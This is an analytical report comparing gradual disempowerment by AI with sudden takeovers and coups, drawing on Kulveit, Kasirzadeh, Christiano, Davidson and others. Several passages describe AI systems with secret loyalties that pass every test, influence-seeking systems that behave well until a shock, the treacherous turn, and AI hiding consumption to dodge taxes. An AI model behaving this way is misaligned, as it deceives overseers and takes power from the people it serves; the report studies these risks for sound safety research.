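# Slow Concentration of Power and Gradual Loss of Control: Are Hard-to-Detect Failures More Dangerous than Sudden Ones?

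## What slow and sudden loss of control mean

Slow concentration of power is the gathering of economic or political power in fewer and fewer hands through many small steps that no one treats as emergencies. In gradual loss of control, a closely related process, people hand decisions to automated systems piece by piece until they can no longer steer the result. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) contrast both with acute failure, a loss of control that happens in one identifiable event or a short burst, such as a military coup or a sudden takeover by an AI system. Some think the slow kind is worse because nothing alerts people until it is too late to undo the change. Others think slowness helps because it gives people time to notice and respond. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from political history and the economics of competition, not from AI.

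### Power, checks and concentration

Power is the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. Stead and Hobbs (2026) adapted this definition from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A landlord who can raise the rent over a tenant's objections, because the tenant has nowhere else to live, has power over that tenant even in years when he leaves the rent alone. Power can therefore grow for a long time before anyone uses it.

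Checks are the means by which others can block, correct or remove a power holder, such as courts, elections, rivals, strikes and refusal to obey. Some are written rules. For example, a sports club may require its treasurer to countersign every payment, so the chair cannot spend the money alone. Others exist only because rulers need people. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have always had to rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could turn against them, and that ordinary people could withhold their labour. These informal checks can disappear without any change in the law.

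Power concentration means that fewer people or bodies have to agree to an important decision. Suppose five siblings inherit a house and can sell it only if all five sign. Over ten years, one of them buys out three of the others, each time at a fair price. Selling the house now takes only two signatures.

Wealth and market share don't measure how many agreements are required, though people often use them as evidence of it. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile of the problem for people choosing a career, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, yet almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Shares in the AI industry are far higher. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced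 semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures are better evidence of where power could gather than of where it already has, because a government may still be able to regulate a supplier with 90% of a market, or a customer may be able to build its own product.

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that actor or group severely disempowers most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment, the process by which a power holder makes itself harder to remove, matters most in this definition, because a monopoly that a court can break up next year is a much smaller problem than one that no court can break up.

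### Speed, visibility and recipient

"Slow" describes how fast power shifts, "unnoticed" describes how visible the shift is, and "nobody in charge" describes who has power at the end. Arguments about slow failure often treat the three as a single idea.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the 1973 Chilean coup as a historical parallel for sudden loss of control to AI. On 11 September 1973, the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The coup was fast and obvious once it began, but even a very visible seizure of power can have a hidden first stage. Officers coordinated in secret, and the public signs pointed away from a coup, since only six months earlier Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%, from 36% in 1970.

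A backdoor, meaning a concealed way into a system, can shift power just as fast with no visible sign. Hadshar describes a version she calls secret loyalties, which she says may become possible as AI advances. Someone trains AI systems to behave as intended in every test while secretly serving one person or a small group. If an army then installs those systems, command of the army has in effect changed hands that day, without the generals knowing.

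Mergers are slow, but anyone can watch them, even if nobody acts on what they see. If twelve airlines become three over fifteen years, each deal has a date, a price and a press release, and a competition authority has probably looked at the larger ones.

Loss of skill is slow and hard to see. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways AI can reduce people's control, because after long use of AI assistance people become less able to do the task and make decisions themselves. For example, doctors who have read scans with software for a decade might no longer be able to read them alone. Their hospital would not discover this until the software failed, because the usual measure of their work, the accuracy of the readings, stays high for as long as the software works.

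Control can pass to a few people, to AI systems, or to institutions that no person steers, and the speed of the change does not determine which. Chile's generals took power in a day, while the owners of three surviving airlines might take fifteen years to gain a comparable hold on their market. In the hospital example, perhaps nobody gains anything. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions, where judges and editors can no longer do their jobs properly even though no one else has taken over.

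One process can have both a slow stage and a sudden one, as the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 shows. Leading US stock indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value on the way down. A very large sell order had set off a wave of selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Chin takes the crash as a precedent for *gradual* loss of control, because the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. It is a weak precedent in one respect, since prices recovered almost at once and no one permanently lost power.

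### Loss of control in writing about AI

Most writing on AI risk uses "loss of control" to mean people losing control of an AI system. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the 2026 International AI Safety Report as describing a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is costly. Company safety policies use the phrase similarly. Elon Musk's company xAI treats loss of control as one of two major categories of risk, alongside malicious use, and Google DeepMind considers models that could undermine human control.

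Chin and colleagues surveyed the literature on loss of control and concluded that even people who discuss it at length rarely define control first. They propose defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they shorten to "setting and getting" goals. The outcome must not be certain anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise, and it must not depend on luck, so a lottery winner did not control winning. On this view, control over things is only a means to achieving goals, and they give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

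They then break control into four requirements, each of which can fail separately:

- The person or group must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. AI systems that choose what people read can distort the sensing part, and judges who defer to software give up some of the deciding.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which is what the swamped courts lack. Chin and colleagues borrow the term "requisite variety" for this from cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation.
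- The parts of the system must pull towards the same ends. In the Netherlands, software that was supposed to catch benefit fraud wrongly flagged applicants.

None of these failures requires a very intelligent machine, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, in their sense, has existed for a long time. Their definition covers slow cases in which no AI system ever rebels, but it is broad enough to also cover an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy. Using one term for that and for the end of human self-government is awkward, so they insist that any claim about control specify who has it and at what level. This report compares slow and sudden failures at the level of whole societies, where loss of control means that people can no longer set common goals and reliably reach them, whether or not an AI system has gained the control they lost. People living under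 a dictator may have lost control in this sense even if his AI systems obey him perfectly and he has therefore lost none in the older sense of the phrase.

The philosopher Adam Bales separates three forms of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A good basketball coach also has power over the team, deciding who trains how and who plays where, but this isn't domination because the players consent to it and benefit from it. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

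AI systems can gain power *to* do things without humans losing any, just as a researcher who cures a cancer grows rich and powerful while patients also benefit. The common argument that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it holds only for power *over* others. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require an extremely strong and still speculative growth of AI power. He is writing about AI systems that actively seize power. He notes but sets aside the possibility that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, which is close to what writers on gradual loss of control have in mind.

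The three forms probably also differ in how easily their victims notice them. Hungry people know they are hungry, but a comfortable population whose votes and opinions no longer affect anything could take much longer to find out.

### From Bostrom to Christiano

The idea of a slow catastrophe entered this literature with Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which classified the ways humanity could permanently lose its potential. *Existential Risks* calls sudden extinctions "bangs" and uses "whimpers" for futures in which an advanced civilisation arises and then drifts, "gradually but irrevocably", towards losing nearly everything people value. Bostrom's main example of a whimper was evolutionary competition wearing away human values over a very long time. He thought this mattered now because near-term choices might put civilisation on a path it could not leave, so the only feasible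 remedy might be never to start down it. He classed a repressive world government, a form of concentrated power, not as a whimper but as a "shriek", a future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow failure, or "whimper", within ordinary institutions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the observation that machine learning is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Police forces can measure reported crime more easily than they can prevent crime, and companies can measure profit more easily than benefit to customers. He argues that as optimisation grows stronger, the measure diverges from the thing it stood for, and correcting the measures eventually becomes too hard for human reasoning. People get richer for a while, and informed observers honestly disagree about whether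 anything is wrong. There may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails." The second half of the post describes a sudden failure, or "bang". Some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, behave well while doing so benefits them, and then fail together during a war or some other shock, when society can no longer recover. Christiano adds that a society that is good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response.

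### The thesis and the four positions

This report examines the thesis that slow shifts of power are more dangerous than sudden failures because people recognise them too late to reverse them. Here, "more dangerous" means less likely to be corrected, so the thesis could still be true if sudden failures were more likely or killed more people.

Two terms make it precise. The detection lag is the time between a real shift of power and the moment when those able to respond recognise it. The point of no return is the level of concentration beyond which the remaining checks can no longer reverse it. Let L be the detection lag, R the time an effective response takes, and T the time from the shift to the point of no return. Correction is possible only if

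L + R < T.

The only reason to worry less about a slow process is that it leaves more time to stop it (T). But twenty years is too short if recognizing the problem (L) takes eighteen years and passing new legislation (R) takes five. Two days can be long enough to stop a coup if soldiers understand what is happening within an hour and refuse orders by the evening. So the thesis is true only if L and R together tend to grow by more than T as the process slows down, which is an empirical question.

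Researchers take four positions on slow and sudden loss of control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) names Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh as the main representatives of the view that civilisation can pass the point of no return without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues write about the gradual disempowerment of people as AI replaces them, and Kasirzadeh about smaller AI harms that accumulate until society collapses. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers takeovers and AI-enabled coups more urgent, because they may be unstoppable by the time anyone sees them, whereas people can study a slow problem and respond as it unfolds. Hadshar worries most about the combination, in which growing wealth and declining public understanding make it easier to seize power, and seizing power brings more wealth and control over information. Jedlička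 doubts that the slow slide would go undisturbed, because the scenarios include every feedback that speeds it up but leave out the conflict and organised resistance that large social changes have usually provoked.

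## The case that slow loss of control is the greater danger

Employers need workers, shops need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People who consider slow loss of control the greater danger think this dependence has done at least as much as elections to make institutions treat people well, and that AI could end it without anyone deciding to.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims:

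1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature makes them do so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
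4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. A rich industry can buy favourable laws, for example, and grow richer under them.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. In the end they may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

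Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want. Voting and boycotts are forms of explicit control. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. For example, a factory might run a free clinic because sick workers can't operate the machines, even if the owner doesn't care about anyone's health. If robots take over the machines, the clinic no longer pays for itself and will probably close, even though the owner is no crueller than before.

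The argument rests mainly on the claim about dependence, which is hard to test. According to the paper, people overlook implicit alignment "because we have never seen its absence." That is a fair explanation of why nobody worries about it, but it also means that nobody has observed a modern society without it. States that live off oil revenue come closest. The sixth claim also needs extra support, because people could lose influence over an economy without starving.

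### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has been about 60% for over a century. The economy therefore depends on people as both buyers and workers, and they can buy mainly because they work. If AI does the work instead, households lose their wages and the influence over production that comes from spending them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take those other jobs as well.

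Economists usually answer that the amount of work isn't fixed and that even a less productive worker can profitably trade with a more productive one. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, accepts this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but he thinks the trouble of dealing with people may come to exceed the value of their work. He points out that firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour.

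Competition pushes firms towards AI, since a company that checks every automated decision by hand will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Firms can also copy software for the price of the computing power, while an expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but face few such costs for AI.

The paper also describes a less obvious pressure, which it calls anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects software to read X-rays by the time she qualifies has little reason to spend ten years becoming a radiologist, and her hospital has little reason to pay for her training. Both invest elsewhere, quite possibly in the software. The resulting shortage of radiologists makes automation more urgent. All this can start before the software works well, and it makes the change harder to undo, because training new radiologists takes ten years.

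Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose people direct 90% of all spending today and automated systems direct the rest. If the economy then grows twentyfold while the human share falls to 9%, people can spend twice as much as before but have a tenth of their former influence over what the economy produces.

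In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop selling goods that only people buy. Duvenaud expects this stage to come late, if at all. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a possibly long period of luxury apartments and cheap services before the machine economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce.

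One objection is that people could simply own the machines and live off the profits. Duvenaud's counterexample is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. By his account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, so the example illustrates relative disempowerment much better than destitution. The step from relative to absolute loss is the weakest part of the economic argument, and Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep at least a small income from ownership for ever.

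### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs, art and media as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed human hosts. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ones did limited damage, because a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists.

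AI can create culture, pass it on and choose what spreads, so a cultural variant might one day thrive without benefiting its human audience. The paper gives one small real example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, will now play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

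Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who make more elaborate traditional art than ever and reach wider audiences with it, but remain marginal in the countries they live in. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people can no longer understand the culture around them, or that an ideology hostile to people survives because it no longer depends on human supporters.

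Most of this is conjecture. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, called culture the least fleshed-out part of the argument. Tom Davidson objects that people would still shape culture as its paying audience. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further than Kulveit's group and argues that the whole process begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014. This is weak support for putting culture first, given that the economic pressures are much easier to see.

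### The state

Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and police, and the officials and judges who apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think this dependence helped make states more responsive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud retells the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began schooling its people in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were beating older kinds of armies, and they needed many educated men. The elites disliked mass schooling but had to compete. Duvenaud infers that if competition once forced rulers to share power, it could also force them to take power back. This inference could be criticized as technological determinism, the assumption that technology dictates how societies develop.

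AI could weaken each form of dependence. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies depends less on productive citizens. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people, unlike automated forces, might refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. A parliament might first ask AI systems for advice on bills, then have them draft the bills, and eventually rely on them to explain existing law.

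Protest also depends on people's jobs. During the COVID pandemic, Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and honked their horns for weeks. Duvenaud says that once trucks drive themselves, nobody will have a big truck to protest with.

Relative disempowerment would look quite attractive. Crime would fall, services would improve, and elections would take place on schedule, but their results would no longer change much. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat its citizens as a nuisance or a threat. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," says Duvenaud, who cares less about whether a human or a machine is in charge than about whether the state still has a use for its people.

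### Why one domain may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the damage would stay contained. Many people would expect it to, because governments can regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and public opinion can turn against both.

Systems can also harm each other through the same channels they use to correct each other. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to push both legislation and public attitudes away from what reformers wanted.

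A correction can also move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That solves the problem of poverty, but it also shifts power from citizens to the government, which used to depend on their taxes and now provides their income. Citizens must then rely on the state's goodwill even as its reasons for that goodwill fade. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state decides what they may read. If they try to control the state through more direct democracy, the state becomes more exposed to whatever is shaping public opinion.

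Finally, the same pressures act on all three domains at once. Companies, governments and individuals each gain something from using AI in place of people, so there may be no healthy domain left to repair the others.

People respond to a loss of power with strikes, votes, taxes and public campaigns, and a gradual loss of control weakens those tools. A society that notices late therefore also responds more slowly. A long detection lag (L) lengthens the response time (R), which makes the condition L + R < T harder to meet. This makes the case stronger than the claim that nobody will notice.

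People might notice a slow loss of control and still fail to stop it. Duvenaud points to the First World War, which people could see coming, and to companies that grow more bureaucratic in full view of their employees. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which governments keep rushing emergency relief to visibly collapsing sectors while neglecting the slow decline of people's role in the economy. The paper offers no measurements.

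### Accumulating shocks and a final trigger

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh raises a similar worry in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts two hypotheses. According to the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

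She distinguishes the two cases by how the damage starts, spreads and grows. In the decisive case, it starts from one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything, and it accelerates in one direction. In the accumulative case, it starts from many ordinary AI systems, each affecting only part of society, and it grows as their effects amplify one another. In her sketch, the accumulative path zigzags because societies partly recover after each shock. People living through it could take each recovery as proof that the system works.

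She illustrates her argument with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Hackers break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and people who no longer believe anything they read cannot agree on what is happening. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

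In this account, the sudden trigger causes a collapse only because years of erosion have left society brittle. A society with sound institutions would restore the power and carry on. Kasirzadeh writes that once the systems are fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could be sufficient. But her own example, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, is not modest. It would be a catastrophe for a healthy society too, so we cannot tell from it how much of the collapse to blame on the erosion.

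She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but most of what it disrupted recovered, so it does little to show that shocks become irreversible. She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis further.

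Other writers often group the two accounts together. Chin defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with a job-loss scenario from Kulveit's group that has no such event. Jedlička also treats them as one class. Both accounts involve a slow build-up and many AI systems with no common plan. But Kasirzadeh describes institutions that break, while Kulveit's group describes institutions that keep working, perhaps better than ever, for ends that have less and less to do with people.

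*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a permanent disempowerment in which people remain numerous and well off but have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Kulveit's scenario can end there without a disaster, whereas Kasirzadeh's needs one. An official who watched for Kasirzadeh's scenario by counting cyberattacks, blackouts and bank failures might see all three decline while Kulveit's scenario unfolded.

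The two accounts also differ in what people fail to notice. In Kasirzadeh's account, people can see problems such as fake videos and mass unemployment but miss how they add up, partly because separate experts assess separate risks. In Kulveit's account, people may not recognise that there is a problem at all.

### Why the alarm might never sound

A coup happens on a particular day, and people can decide then whether to protest in the streets. Gradual disempowerment consists of many small shifts, none much worse than the one before. For example, a parliament might first ask AI systems for advice and years later rely on them to explain its own laws, and it would be hard to say when voters should have objected.

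Prosperity would also hide the change, because governments and voters usually judge whether things are going well by wages and GDP. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers in such an economy would get their best pay rises shortly before losing their bargaining power, and GDP would grow throughout.

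Each step may also be voluntary and sensible for the person who takes it. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people do, a hospital that insists on human surgeons is risking its patients' lives. Duvenaud compares using a human surgeon in that situation to letting a child perform the operation on "Take Your Kid to Work Day". Through many such decisions, even a society that would much rather keep people in charge could end up replacing them.

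*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how willingly people hand over decisions. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. The most common severe problem was distortion of beliefs, which appeared in severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to romantic partners, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them as written. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

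In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with this potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues could not determine why.

The ratings support the idea that disempowering steps can feel good when people take them, but they don't show that those steps add up to a broader loss of control. The study measured risks to individual users, mostly without data on what they did next, and it notes that the ratings might reflect a real human wish to defer. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study isn't independent support for that paper's argument.

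Responsibility is also spread so widely that no one feels it. The AI systems do what their owners ask, the owners do what competition forces them to do, and politicians don't want their country to fall behind. People who wanted to resist would have to change the incentives of almost everyone, including themselves, whereas people resisting a dictator know whom to remove.

### Do people stop noticing slow change?

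Kasirzadeh calls her account a "boiling frog scenario", after the story that a frog will jump out of hot water but stay in slowly heating water until it dies. Real frogs try to get out as the water warms, but people might still behave like the frog in the story, and a study of the weather has tested something close to this.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how long people keep finding unusual temperatures worth mentioning. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of weather words to identify posts about weather, and checked its accuracy by hand on 6,000 posts. They then compared the number of weather posts in each county and week with the local temperature, and with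 how far temperatures in that week of the year had departed from the 1981–1990 average over the previous 15 years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. In cold weeks, people stopped commenting more on temperatures 3°C below the old average once their county had experienced them for more than about five years in a row. Unusual heat in humid places became unremarkable even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

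Moore and colleagues checked whether people had stopped talking about the cold because they no longer minded it. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years of exposure, and the researchers found no sign that the effect faded.

From the data they worked out what people seem to treat as normal weather. In simplified form, the baseline B in year t is a weighted average of the temperatures T in the same place and season between two and eight years earlier:

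B(t) = w₂T(t−2) + w₃T(t−3) + … + w₈T(t−8)

The weights w add up to one, and the years from two to four back count most. If the temperature rises by a steady g degrees a year, this baseline rises just as fast but lags by g × m, where m is the average age of the memories. Suppose g is 0.05°C and m is four years. The weather then seems 0.2°C too warm after ten years and still does after sixty, when it is 3°C warmer than at the start. With a moving baseline, people's alarm depends on the speed of a change, not its size. In climate projections for a century of high emissions, Moore and colleagues found that the weather would seem only slightly warm relative to such a baseline, and that about a quarter of years would seem cool.

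This is good evidence for a shifting baseline, meaning a sense of what is normal that moves along with the change. It is weaker evidence about power, because the number of posts about a subject measures how much people discuss it, not what they know. People who no longer mention the broken lift in their building still know that it is broken. The study covers only average temperatures, and it suggests that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. Climate scientists also noticed global warming with thermometers while the public's sense of normal was shifting. A society whose experts have a short detection lag can still respond slowly, because governments tend to act when voters are paying attention.

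The speed of the change also matters. Nobody has shown that people judge power as they judge weather, but if they did, a steady change over sixty years would never seem bigger than about 7% of its true size, or four years' worth out of sixty. The same change over ten years would seem up to 40% of its true size, and people would probably notice. Some of those who fear gradual disempowerment expect it to be fairly quick. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 40% chance that humanity would cede control in this way between 2030 and 2040, with extinction to follow. If it happened that fast, shifting baselines would hide much less, and the argument would have to rest on prosperity, scattered responsibility and weakened tools of response.

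### What they recommend

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work. Governments and researchers should measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. They should limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate. They should strengthen people's influence through faster, more representative democratic procedures and through AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They should also study how to keep a whole civilisation of people and machines serving human ends, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment".

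The paper predicts that the limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because each one gives up some benefit, and the bigger the benefit, the stronger the temptation to evade the rule. If one country holds back alone, the most powerful economies may end up belonging to states where people have the least say. The tax on AI revenue also conflicts with the paper's own warning about redistribution, because it makes the state depend on AI profits and people depend on the state.

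*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It concludes that legislators must pass the tax before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens, because afterwards nobody in power will want it. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, to deal with the decisive kind of risk.

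None of this amounts to a solution, as its supporters mostly admit. *Gradual Disempowerment* states that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though its authors believe intervention is still possible. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomes the paper but knows of no good solution either. Duvenaud later helped organise a conference on whether any good and stable arrangement exists for a world with AI at or above human level, and he told 80,000 Hours that it had produced "no slam dunks". He suspects that the only stable good outcomes need strong global coordination, which also frightens him because a world government that got it wrong might be impossible to remove.

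## The case that sudden seizures of power are the greater danger

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, would leave most work on gradual disempowerment for later. He argues that by the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, and the people or AI systems behind it will fight hard against anyone who tries, so defences have to be in place beforehand. A gradual process gives people years to study it as it happens, and he expects them to respond much better then than they could today. They might also have powerful AI to help them, since in most versions of the scenario AI systems serve people imperfectly but don't deliberately sabotage them. He also argues that if everyone were losing everything, they would all want to fix the problem.

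Davidson's argument is partly about which danger to work on first, and people could accept that order while still thinking that slow loss of control is the greater danger. But Davidson also predicts that a slow process will leave enough time to correct it. This assumes that people will still be able to respond later, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt because they think strikes, votes and taxes lose their force as AI replaces people. Davidson expects AI to make up for much of this loss, which would require AI systems to give honest warnings and people to act on them.

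Other researchers say the time to prepare is now, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (October 2026). One of them called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem." Duvenaud co-wrote the original paper but partly agrees with Davidson. He thinks work on the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power, still gets too little money, and that gradual disempowerment is a much less "shovel-ready" field.

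### Everyone, or almost everyone?

Davidson also doubts that gradual disempowerment would take power from every human unless AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued something other than what the people they work for want. He says he has not heard a version of this without misalignment that is about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. He thinks that without misalignment, a few people would end up holding the power that everyone else had lost. He guesses that all humans losing power even though engineers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

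Davidson accepts much of the case for fearing slow change. He agrees that a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them, and that markets and competition could take power away from most people while the elite let it happen, without anyone plotting it. He worries more about coups because they would concentrate power further. So his objection is strong against the claim that all humans will lose control, but it does little to show that most people couldn't lose it slowly.

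### Who would own the machines?

People will stop earning wages if AI does all the work, but some will still own companies, shares and land. Davidson sees no reason for these owners' share of income to fall, because they can have AI invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can keep adding copies until the wage barely covers the cost of computing power, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

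Kulveit replied that these remedies make people depend more on the state. Property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, he said, though Americans and Britons tend to think of them as very stable. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state, so he didn't see what would change. A colleague responding for Kulveit pointed out that wages limit how much a theft can hurt, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn next month's rent. Without wages, everyone would be like a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension. The law would protect property no less than before, but people would have nothing to fall back on if it failed.

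Kulveit also doubts that people control all the income collected in their name. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has that control.

Ordinary people may also find it hard to invest in the right assets. Kulveit's colleague noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good the advice they received. A reader objected that the same legal restrictions would shut out AI systems at least as firmly, and so would give AI no advantage over people. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would favour people who are legally allowed to invest, which again would concentrate power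 among some humans rather than take it from all of them.

The argument about AI wages is the weakest part of his case. One critic compared it to claiming that companies can never grow because competition pushes their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn a little more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build a lasting lead. The critic added that monkeys could have used the same argument to reassure themselves about humans, reasoning that humans would multiply until they had nothing to spare. Davidson replied that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas an AI economy would supply its human owners. That difference matters for as long as the owners can enforce their claims. Davidson did find it interesting when the critic suggested that AI systems could escape the tax by passing off their own consumption as business investment.

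### Who would decide what people want?

Davidson expects AI to produce most of what people read and watch, but people would still pay for it, so they could reward the culture they like. If AI exploited someone's psychological weaknesses, that person would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people who were flourishing instead.

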